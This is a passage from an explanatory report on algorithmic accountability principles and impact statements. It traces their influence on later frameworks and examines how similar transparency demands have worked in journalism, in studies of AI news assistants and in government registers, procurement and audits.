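In Germany, the Principles became groundwork for another set of guidelines. Rohde compared them with two other sets of principles for the Bertelsmann Stiftung and praised the Social Impact Statement in particular, because its concrete steps make it easier for an operator to comply and to believe that compliance is possible. Rohde also thought publishing the statement would be useful where full disclosure would be risky, because the public could judge a system's likely effects without seeing its code or private data.

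The Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation and the think tank iRights.Lab then developed nine rules with the help of almost 500 people. They consulted 40 experts, opened the draft to public comments online and launched the *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, or Algo.Rules, in March 2019. They say on their website that they closely analysed the Principles beforehand, along with two other sets of principles and several further sources. The Principles therefore influenced the project as a whole, but no individual rule can be traced to them with confidence.

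Several of the rules resemble the outline. The operator must define who is responsible, explain the system in plain terms, provide a way to complain, and consider whether a simpler system would work without a significant loss of quality. It must also assess the expected impact before use, and reassess it regularly if the system learns from data or its setting changes often. The reassessment rule would cover the city's yearly retraining.

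The Algo.Rules also say that an operator should not use a system if people can't keep control of it and change it when necessary. This rule may be a response to Rohde, who had criticised all three sets for failing to consider prohibitions, although the organisers don't confirm it. If the city bought a tool whose supplier wouldn't let anyone adjust how it treats work history, the outline would let the city record that limitation and carry on, but the Algo.Rules would give it a strong reason not to use the tool.

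The rules apply to everyone involved, including executives and those who commission a system. They leave out moral norms so that people in different cultures can use them. The operator must consider the risk of discrimination and check that the system is legal, but no rule prohibits discriminatory effects, as the fairness principle does.

### Less certain links

The World Wide Web Foundation, co-founded by the web's inventor, released three papers on technology in low- and middle-income countries in July 2017, according to its *White paper series* (2017). One of them, Sangokoya's *Algorithmic accountability*, surveys ways to find and address algorithmic harm in different countries. A comment on downes.ca, a blog about education and technology, describes a report with Diakopoulos's four kinds of decision and the same five principles. This is probably Sangokoya's paper. If so, the principles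 had reached an international development organisation within eight months, but the matching lists don't show how much the paper relied on the principles.

*The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage*, by Benjamin Lee, presents a checklist for libraries and museums that apply machine learning to their collections. Before writing it, Lee surveyed existing checklists and sorted them into dataset assessments, model assessments, algorithmic impact assessments and toolkits, placing the Principles among the impact assessments. Lee's checklist draws on all four categories, so the Principles are one of many influences on it. Like a Social Impact Statement, a completed checklist is meant to be published, in this case with the project's results.

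### Similar work without a proven link

In January 2017, two months after the Principles appeared, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, issued seven closely similar principles through its American policy council. ACM SIGAI (2017), the society's special interest group on artificial intelligence, reports that the American and European councils later reissued them jointly. In *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, ACM credits the statement to its own working group and says that it follows the ACM Code of Ethics. The two sets of principles may be similar only because both groups were responding to the same controversies.

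The two documents also treat audits differently. USACM, the American council, wants institutions to record their models, algorithms, data and decisions so that these can be audited when harm is suspected. The Principles emphasise access to the running system, such as through an API. If a claimant complains a year after losing her payments, an API will show how today's tool would treat her, but only the city's records can show why last year's version flagged her. A good statement would therefore promise both access to the running system and records of past versions and decisions.

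ACM replaced its seven principles with nine in 2022. Clarkson University, whose computer scientist Jeanna Matthews was a lead author, lists the new set, which includes maintainability and limiting environmental impact. Biometric Update's *ACM adds to its list of principles on responsible algorithmic systems* reports that legitimacy and competency is also new. ACM's *Principles for the Responsible Design of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) states that, under this principle, designers need explicit authorisation, expertise in the field and a scientific basis for the system's intended use. The people affected should also widely regard the designers as legitimate. The city would therefore have to establish that it should score claimants at all, which the Social Impact Statement assumes.

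The AI Now Institute wrote its 2018 framework, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, for public agencies. It includes much of what the Social Impact Statement lacks. An agency tells the public which systems it uses or plans to buy and assesses their likely effects. Outside researchers can review the systems, the public can comment before the agency goes ahead, and people can challenge an inadequate assessment. A benefits adviser could have used the comment period to warn the city about claimants with several short jobs. Lee traces this approach to environmental impact statements. Lee and Katyal both discuss the framework alongside the Principles, but neither claims that one came from the other.

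Datasheets and model cards are narrower than a Social Impact Statement. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and describes its contents, why and how it was collected, how it was cleaned and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses and reports its performance, often separately for different groups. Both overlap with the outline's steps on training data and error rates, but the idea for datasheets came from the electronics industry, where components come with specification sheets.

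These documents would be most useful to an operator that buys its system. The supplier could provide a datasheet and a model card, and the city could attach them to its own statement. The city would still have to measure error rates among its own claimants, because the results in a model card come from the supplier's test data.

| Work | Which of the five principles it contains | What it adds | Link to the Principles |
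|---|---|---|---|
| Katyal | Fairness and accuracy; responsibility in part | Separate roles, comparison of alternatives | Cites them for one of six criteria |
| Kanellopoulos | All five | Technical questions about the algorithm | Cites them and reuses their wording |
| *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems* | Responsibility, explainability and auditability; accuracy and fairness in part | Competence, security, labelling, a rule against using systems that people can't control | Organisers studied them as groundwork |
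| ACM, 2017 | All five, some under different names | Awareness of bias, records of past decisions | None shown |
| ACM, 2022 | Responsibility, explainability and auditability; accuracy and fairness within other principles | Legitimacy, security and privacy, maintainability, environmental impact | None shown; updates ACM's own 2017 list |
| AI Now, 2018 | Responsibility, auditability and fairness; explainability and accuracy in part | Public notice, public comment, outside review | None shown |
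| Datasheets | Explainability and accuracy, for data only | Recommended uses of a dataset | None shown |
| Model cards | Accuracy and fairness; explainability in part | Intended uses of a model | None shown |

### Has anyone published one?

No operator is known to have published a Social Impact Statement in this form. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue, so the listing is not evidence of quality or adoption. Users can describe their experience with the tool, but the entry contains no use cases. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used it, because use cases are volunteered and a company may have used the questions privately.

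One likely reason is that nobody had to publish one. In *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, a paper for a business ethics course in Belgium, Otjacques (2017) thought the guiding questions could give companies a good starting point. But Otjacques was surprised that companies didn't have to report on decisions made by algorithms, when they already reported on their finances and often on their environmental impact. A company that volunteered a statement would have exposed its error rates to customers and journalists while its competitors kept theirs private.

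## How do the Principles apply to journalism?

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* does not mention journalism. The connection comes from Diakopoulos's own research, which covers news organisations both as operators, when they use software to write, rank or recommend news, and as investigators, when they examine other people's systems.

The Principles are an imperfect fit for software that writes news stories. They concern decisions with a social impact, such as hiring or sentencing, and a program that writes up a company's financial results makes no such decision. It can still do harm if investors act on a wrong figure or a story accuses the wrong person.

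### Earnings stories written by software

By early 2016, the Associated Press (AP) was publishing thousands of automated articles on corporate earnings every quarter. The company Automated Insights produced them from structured data. For *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Diakopoulos searched Google for corrections to such articles and got thousands of results. Some of the errors were minor, such as the wrong location for a company. Others reversed the news, such as reporting that a company had missed expectations when it had beaten them.

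The search doesn't give an error rate, because many websites reprint the same AP story and Diakopoulos did not count the articles that needed no correction. The search was possible only because the articles carried a line naming the software.

An error can also occur when all the data is right. In July 2015, an automated AP story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year. Netflix had just split each share into seven, so although the value of an investor's holding had roughly doubled, each share was worth about two-sevenths of the old price, a fall of 71%. Checking the records by hand would not have caught the error, which occurred because the program had no rule for share splits. Under the responsibility principle, AP would need an editor who can correct the story, alert the websites that reprinted it and have the program changed before the next company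 splits its shares.

### Five kinds of information to disclose

In spring 2015, Diakopoulos was the lead organiser of a workshop at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. About 50 people from the news media and academia discussed automatically written news, simulations and predictions in stories, and algorithmic curation (using software to choose what readers see). They arrived at five categories of information that an organisation might disclose.

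| Category | What a newsroom would disclose | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The editorial purpose, and who controls and oversees the algorithm | Responsibility |
| Data | Its accuracy, completeness and age, and how staff collected and edited it | Explainability and accuracy |
| Model | The inputs, their weights and the assumptions | Explainability |
| Inferences | Error rates, confidence, and what staff do about known errors | Accuracy |
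| Algorithmic presence | Whether an algorithm is in use, and what it has filtered out | None |

The Principles omit the item in the last row. A newspaper could publish a full Social Impact Statement, and a reader of one of its articles might still not know that software wrote it.

The workshop's list has larger gaps. It includes no way for readers to get errors corrected, no access for outsiders to test the system, and no comparison of effects on different groups. For example, if a news app showed older readers fewer stories about training courses, its publisher could disclose every input and weight without anyone measuring the difference.

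### Why newsrooms hesitated

Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska wrote up the workshop as a focus-group study, *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media*. In a summary for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Diakopoulos arranged the information in four layers: data, model, inferences and interface. The interface layer covers how a newsroom presents its disclosures to readers. He no longer treated human involvement as a separate category, because people's choices affect every layer.

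The obstacles were mostly practical. Newsrooms worried that disclosure would give away proprietary methods and help people manipulate their systems. They also worried about the cost of preparing the information, which they had little incentive to bear, and participants feared that too much detail would overwhelm readers. Since the participants were professionals and academics, the study is better evidence of what newsrooms might be willing to disclose than of what readers would use.

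In January 2016, BuzzFeed News published an investigation into professional tennis players who might have lost matches on purpose. Its reporters had looked for matches with unusually large swings in the betting odds. They avoided overwhelming readers by publishing a simple explanation for most people, a detailed method for those who wanted more, and the annotated source code for anyone who wanted to repeat the analysis.

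BuzzFeed withheld the players' names because the statistics did not prove match-fixing. Students at Stanford University collected the original data again, matched it to BuzzFeed's anonymized version and identified all 15 players. Diakopoulos did not conclude that BuzzFeed had been too open, but the players also had a stake in how much it disclosed. The Principles offer the players little because they leave out privacy. A newsroom could publish less of its analysis and let a designated reviewer see all of it, though this would make independent checks harder.

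### Newsroom rules for generative AI

News organisations now use AI for much more than earnings reports. The Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* (2026) describes Katya Gorchinskaya's J·Index, a database with examples from 142 countries.

Many newsrooms have written rules for generative AI that usually require a person to review the output and the newsroom to disclose substantial use. In August 2023, AP told its journalists to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material, so a reporter has to verify a chatbot's claim before using it.

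Two non-binding international texts followed in November 2023. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders (RSF) launched with partner organisations, holds media outlets accountable for everything they publish. It calls for independent evaluation of AI systems before journalists use them, and for a public record of the systems each outlet uses. The Council of Europe's guidelines start earlier, with the decision whether to use AI, and include a checklist for buying it. They are more useful than the Principles to a newspaper that buys its tools, because the Principles address developers.

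Both make publishers responsible for correcting errors, and publishers that use AI have had many to correct. The technology website CNET reviewed 77 articles it had written with AI and, by January 2023, had corrected 41 of them. Bloomberg corrected at least three dozen AI-written summaries in the first months of 2025.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement in which 10 of the 15 recommended books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI for the list without checking it, an outside company had supplied the supplement, and the newsroom had not reviewed it. The paper removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for that issue. This comes close to meeting the responsibility principle, since the paper compensated subscribers even though the mistake began with a supplier. But a review before printing would have cost less and would have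 kept real authors' names off invented titles.

### Disclosure and its cost

American newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI in an article. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran 186,000 articles, published by about 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, through software that detects AI-written text. It classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles and found only five that disclosed any use of AI. Some of the other 95 may have been flagged by mistake, but errors are unlikely to account for most of them.

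Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24% of respondents in nine countries recalled seeing a label on AI-made content in the past week. They may not have seen it on a news site.

In an earlier experiment, Felix Simon and Benjamin Toff found that Americans trusted a news organisation less when it labelled an article as AI-generated, although they did not rate the article as less accurate or fair. Listing the article's sources largely removed the effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States and found that an "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, mainly because people assumed AI had written them without human help.

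Surveys support this. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The figure was also 12% in 2025, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people, according to *What the public wants*.

A newsroom that discloses its use of AI can therefore lose trust it would have kept by staying silent, which is the incentive problem that Diakopoulos and Koliska's participants identified. The experiments suggest a better label than "AI-generated", one that states what the software did, who checked the result and which sources the article relies on. Such a label would combine the workshop's notice of algorithmic presence with the plain explanation that the Principles require.

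### How often AI assistants misreport the news

People increasingly get their news from AI assistants that summarise publishers' work. The largest test of these summaries is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part.

In late May and early June 2025, broadcasters in a study by the EBU and BBC put 30 common questions to the free versions of four AI assistants, in 14 languages. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions. In a toolkit based on the study, the EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

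| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's high total came mainly from sourcing problems, such as missing links or links to pages that did not support the claim. The assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22% of answers. Several answers named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and one of them also gave the date he died. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant issues with those quotes, and the assistants seem to have invented some of them.

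The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), including extra ones that broadcasters had added. The rate had been 3% in an earlier BBC test, so the assistants had become more likely to answer but were still unreliable.

The 45% figure has limits because the raters worked for the broadcasters whose reporting was at stake, and because the result depends heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

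Performance was already improving in 2025. In the BBC's own results, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue in the first test, compared with 37% of 237 in the second. The 95% interval for that fall is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The share of answers with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval for that fall includes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the assistants answered the same questions and tended to struggle with the same ones. The comparison may also understate the progress, because the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants.

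In EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the organisers said they were looking for ways to keep repeating the research. No later round is known. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Companies have since replaced the models the journalists tested, so the study doesn't measure the error rate of today's assistants.

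### Who should put a misreported story right?

One answer in the test concerned Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court had quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT, citing the BBC, claimed Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article, the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint.

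If the police had complained to the BBC, its editors could only have pointed to their accurate article. Only OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, could change the assistant, so OpenAI is the operator under the Principles. It owes the police a visible way to report the error and a named person who can fix it. It owes the BBC the same, because the answer attached the BBC's name to a false claim.

Such errors can also reduce trust in the publisher. The EBU and BBC cite a separate BBC survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. People blamed both the AI company and the news brand. AI companies also benefit from these brands. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey on how much the credibility of AI answers depends on the publishers they cite. This strengthens the case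 for holding AI companies responsible for errors in answers that cite a publisher.

A correction on the publisher's website would reach few of the people misled by a chatbot's answer. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources. The AI company could place a correction in the conversation where the error appeared. It would need to keep a record of the answer, since the same question may produce a different one the next day. It would then need to repeat the question in several languages to check whether the fix had worked.

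Publishers still have duties. Copilot, for example, cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. Putting a prominent date and a note on old health stories would make that mistake less likely. A publisher that runs its own assistant becomes the operator. The European media project ChatEurope restricts its chatbot to checked news articles. This removes bad sources, but the chatbot can still misread good ones, as the assistants in the EBU test often did.

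### Investigating Uber's prices

Journalists also examine operators that may not want scrutiny, which Diakopoulos calls algorithmic accountability reporting. The reporter samples a system's inputs and outputs to investigate its influence, mistakes or biases. ProPublica's study of COMPAS is the best-known example, and Diakopoulos's 2015 investigation of Uber, published in *The Washington Post*, is a simple one.

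1. **Find a claim to test.** Uber raises fares when demand is high, which it calls surge pricing. The company said this would "encourage more drivers to go online".
2. **Decide what each explanation predicts.** If higher fares bring in new drivers, waits should get shorter in the expensive area without getting longer elsewhere. If they only move drivers who are already working, one area gains what another loses.
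3. **Collect the outputs.** Diakopoulos gathered a month of Uber's prices in Washington, D.C.
4. **Compare the results with the claim.** The analysis indicated that surge pricing redistributed drivers already on the road instead of adding new ones.
5. **Ask who is affected.** Neighbourhoods with lower prices would have fewer cars and longer waits.

The last step led to another story. A member of Diakopoulos's lab studied service across the city and found that riders in some neighbourhoods waited far longer than those in others. OpenNews' *How I Investigated Uber Surge Pricing in D.C* recounts that the project became a story about race, although it had not started as one.

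Christo Wilson, who later co-wrote the Principles, measured Uber's prices in other cities with colleagues that year. They found that surges slightly increased the supply of cars but reduced passenger demand much more. Most surges lasted less than five minutes, so a driver who set off for a busy area could arrive after the higher fare had ended. These results qualify the Washington finding, because surges may have brought out a few extra drivers, but they also suggest that Uber's explanation was incomplete.

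Uber responded that Wilson's report relied on "extremely limited, public data", according to NPR (2015). The objection is partly fair, because outsiders can't see when each driver logs on and have to infer it from prices, waiting times and the cars visible in the app. But Uber held the records that could have settled the question. Redistribution isn't always bad, since moving a fixed number of cars towards the people who will pay most can be efficient. No one can judge from the data alone whether it is fair to the neighbourhoods that lose cars.

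### Testing chatbots on propaganda

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a similar investigation of AI products. Its reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, and wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test of six chatbots and four search engines using 30 questions.

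The testers worded their questions as if the falsehood were true. After Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. A good answer has to reject the premise before explaining anything. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

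Thirty questions are enough to reveal a large difference but not to rank similar products. The comparison with search engines is also uneven, because a search engine can return links without endorsing them. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells data on false claims to AI companies.

A month later, however, RSF found that chatbots were passing on material from state media sanctioned by the European Union, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Both results can be right, since a chatbot may reject a famous falsehood and still use a sanctioned outlet as a source for something else. A newsroom judging chatbots as news sources should test both whether they reject falsehoods and which outlets they draw on.

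Neither the Uber study nor the NPR test needed the company's permission, which is the main strength of this kind of reporting. Its weakness is that reporters have limited access. NPR could show how chatbots responded to its own questions, but not how often real users ask such questions or how many believe a false answer. Reporters who investigated Amsterdam's welfare-fraud system had the city's cooperation and could examine much more of its inner workings.

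## How have the same demands worked in government?

In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Diakopoulos argued that governments and companies have different reasons to answer for their algorithms. Citizens elect a government and give it power over them, so its legitimacy depends on how accountable it is to them. A company has no such mandate, but a boycott may push it to explain itself, and it may find that letting customers dispute wrong labels improves its data. Otherwise, outsiders can do little more than urge it to be open.

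Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, make a similar argument from democratic theory. They imagine a company that sells software to a government for high-stakes decisions. Its chief executive has sounder principles than anyone in office, and the software leaves the community better off. But officials don't understand how it works, so they can't give the public the real reasons for a decision. Loi and Spielkamp hold that accountability is part of self-government as well as a way to prevent bad results. On their view, the community can object to the software despite its benefits, because people lose self-government when someone they did not elect sets the rules out of sight.

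The argument is persuasive for benefits, visas and policing, where people can't choose another provider. But public and private are harder to separate in practice, because governments buy much of their software from private companies. The Principles for Accountable Algorithms don't make this distinction, so the same requests apply to a tax office and a dating app.

### A right to run the software

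The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and the states have similar laws. People have sometimes used these laws to get information about algorithms. In 1992, a court ordered the Federal Highway Administration to disclose how it weighted the factors in its safety ratings for carriers.

However, an agency doesn't have to create a record to answer a request. Diakopoulos gives the example of a program that works out a person's probable race, uses it in a later step and never saves it. No document contains that information, so the agency has nothing to release. Agencies can also withhold trade secrets in software they bought.

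Diakopoulos therefore proposed a Freedom of Information Processing Act. A member of the public could send test data to an agency, which would have to run the data through its algorithm and return the results. The agency would not have to hand over any code or formulas. A journalist could use this process to run a paired test for racial bias.

The act would make the auditability principle a legal right. The two are connected through Diakopoulos, who proposed the act in February 2016 and co-wrote the Principles later that year. The act would have the same limits as any black-box audit. Congress has not passed such a law.

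### What records requests have produced

Diakopoulos's *We need to know the algorithms the government uses* (2016) describes a test of the existing laws. In autumn 2015, University of Maryland students asked all 50 states for documents, data, validation studies, contracts and source code relating to algorithms used in criminal justice.

Only Oregon supplied a mathematical description of such an algorithm, listing the 16 variables in its model of reoffending and their weights. North Dakota sent a spreadsheet with the equation for parole review dates. Idaho and New Mexico described their risk assessments but not how they were developed or checked. Nine states refused because a company owned the information. Colorado replied that software was not a "document" under its law.

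Some of the failures had simpler causes. The students often couldn't tell which agency to ask, and some officials did not know what a "criminal justice algorithm" was. Diakopoulos thought "risk assessment tools" would have been a better phrase. The project lasted one semester, so a persistent requester could probably get more than the students did.

In a broader test published in 2018, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, including tools for policing, bail and child welfare. Only one jurisdiction gave them both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Many agencies had never obtained this information from their suppliers, so a stronger records law would not have helped in those cases.

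Katherine Fink examined laws, court rulings and federal agencies' responses to requests for algorithms, and found policy and practice inconsistent. A person's chance of seeing the rules behind a decision therefore depends partly on which office made it. These three studies test auditability and explainability together, because a person needs the weights and the validation study both to check a score and to understand it.

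### Canada's scored assessment

Canada requires federal departments to publish an assessment before they use an automated system. The assessment resembles a Social Impact Statement, but there is no evidence that officials took the idea from the Principles.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems developed or procured after April 2020, according to the government wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* on GCcollab. It covers both systems that make decisions alone and those that only assist an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists benefits, permits and entry to Canada among the decisions covered, and includes decisions about people outside the country. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* provides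 for a review every two years. Consultation for the fourth review closed in January 2025, and the revised version took effect on 24 June 2025. Departments had a year to make older systems comply.

The assessment is an online questionnaire. Answers about risk add points to an impact score, and answers about safeguards add points to a mitigation score. If a department earns at least 80% of the possible mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its impact score. The result, as a share of the maximum, determines the level:

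| Level | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% |
| II | 26–50% |
| III | 51–75% |
| IV | 76–100% |

Duties increase with the level. At levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision. If a system scores 55%, it is at level III. Strong answers about safeguards reduce the score to 0.85 × 55%, or about 47%, which is level II, where the department may automate the final decision. The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions, but also to overstate them.

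*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared one completed assessment with what applicants experienced. The assessed system sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity. It can approve an applicant's eligibility, but officers make every refusal and final decision. Officers aren't told the system's rules or analysis, so that these don't influence them.

As documented, this system does well on explainability because it uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that a person can follow. Outside reviewers at the National Research Council recommended trying more complex models, but the immigration department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The department also reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of cases in which officers overrode the system. The assessment put the system at level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms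 as "little to no impact".

Outsiders can verify little of this. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer, and the department has not published many of the documents mentioned in the assessment. The assessment also contains little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses.

To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic and read the three groups specific to temporary visas, about 5% of the total. Applicants were trying to work out the rules from one another's results. One asked why a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour layover had been refused for insufficient funds. Others compared waiting times or asked whether a US visa would speed things up. A pregnant woman needed her parents' help before her November due date and didn't know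 whether to reapply. The assessment hardly treats such waiting as a harm.

These posts are weak evidence about the algorithm, because people who post on Reddit are not typical applicants and officers issued their refusals. But the posts do show that a department can explain a system to its reviewers without explaining anything to the people the system sorts, although the Principles call for both. Das and colleagues cite Diakopoulos's February 2016 article, which connects their study to his work but is not evidence of where Canada's rules came from.

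### Public registers

A register tells people that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask for an explanation or an audit. Registers are therefore related to explainability and auditability, but the Principles do not require operators to disclose that a system exists.

In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing a tool's purpose, owner, data and risks. The government published it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, though by policy rather than law. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In January 2025, there were only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The register has grown since, but you can't tell from the number of records how many tools are missing.

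The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and had more than 1,000 entries by the end of 2025. It has large gaps, although it looks far more complete than the British one. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The register is still large because it also covers municipalities and simpler algorithms.

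American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compared the 2024 and 2025 editions, matching the uses that appeared in both. For some entries, agencies had to state whether the use had an authority to operate, the security approval that a federal information system needs. They did so for 46.2% of those entries in 2024 and 46.0% in 2025.

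The total stayed stable, but individual departments' answers changed greatly. The Justice Department went from answering for none of its uses to answering for all of them, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did almost the reverse. At the Interior Department, 75.4% of answers were "yes" in one edition and 88.4% were "no" in the next. The department may have lost approvals, changed its procedure or read the question differently. Readers can't tell which, because each edition replaces the last with no explanation of the changes. This is another reason to keep dated versions of a Social Impact Statement.

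### What vendors tell the governments they sell to

A city that doesn't get information about a system before signing the contract may never get it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, therefore asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions. The questions cover much of what the explainability and accuracy principles require, although the form's stated sources are model cards and a similar sheet from IBM.

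In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied all 39 FactSheets that the coalition held in October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale, then resolved their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at describing what a product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and 7 the highest. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Another claimed "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any model's training data.

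Vendors did no better at reporting performance. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure but gave no number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy" based on internal tests that it did not describe. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so cities could not compare products.

The interviews help explain this. Completed sheets can appear in a public, searchable registry, and several vendors treated theirs as advertising. Others feared that competitors would obtain their answers through records requests. Some vendors did not have the information because they had built their product on another company's model. Agencies wanted evidence of quality, but some lacked the staff to interpret it.

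Vendors that join a coalition on AI governance may be more forthcoming than most, which makes the results more worrying. Still, a vague sheet doesn't prove that a product is bad. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the sheets to start a conversation and rely on audits, trials and their own tests to judge quality.

An agency can also require disclosure in its contracts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* proposes that agencies weigh bidders' commitments to openness alongside price and make data sharing a condition of the contract. This would address the refusals that Diakopoulos's students met, because an agency with a contractual right to disclose could no longer blame the supplier. Small towns have less bargaining power, so a shared clause from a group like the GovAI Coalition would probably work better for them than writing their own.

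### An audit of Barcelona's employment service

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers. An analyst turns a vacancy into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of this process by the firm Eticas. The audit tests the fairness principle. It also tests auditability, since neither the auditors nor the agency could see how TalentClue ranks people.

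The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. At each step, the auditors divided one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. They treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. That threshold comes from American employment guidelines and has no equivalent in Spanish or EU law.

Overall, the service seemed to treat women fairly, as they made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even.

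| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were therefore as likely as men to make the shortlist for part-time and low-paid work, but less likely to make it for full-time and better-paid work. In 15 of 20 sectors, the service also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than men.

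The audit can't show why, because it had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24% of records did not give the candidate's gender. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty, because the same person can appear in many pairings. The reassuring figure for hiring is also doubtful, since the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' final decisions.

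Results for small groups need more caution. Only 285 entries concerned non-binary candidates, of whom about 10 reached a shortlist. The paper reports that 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU reached employers, but it gives the size of that group as 242, and 0.077% of 242 is less than one person, so the two figures must refer to different things. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

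The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading. Galdón-Clavell concludes that operators need continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators. Eticas has an interest in that conclusion because it sells evaluations, but the figures support it.

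The agency's simplest remedy would be to save the filters and keywords used in each search, along with the profiles that TalentClue left out. The next auditor could then distinguish the effects of the analyst's choices from those of the platform.

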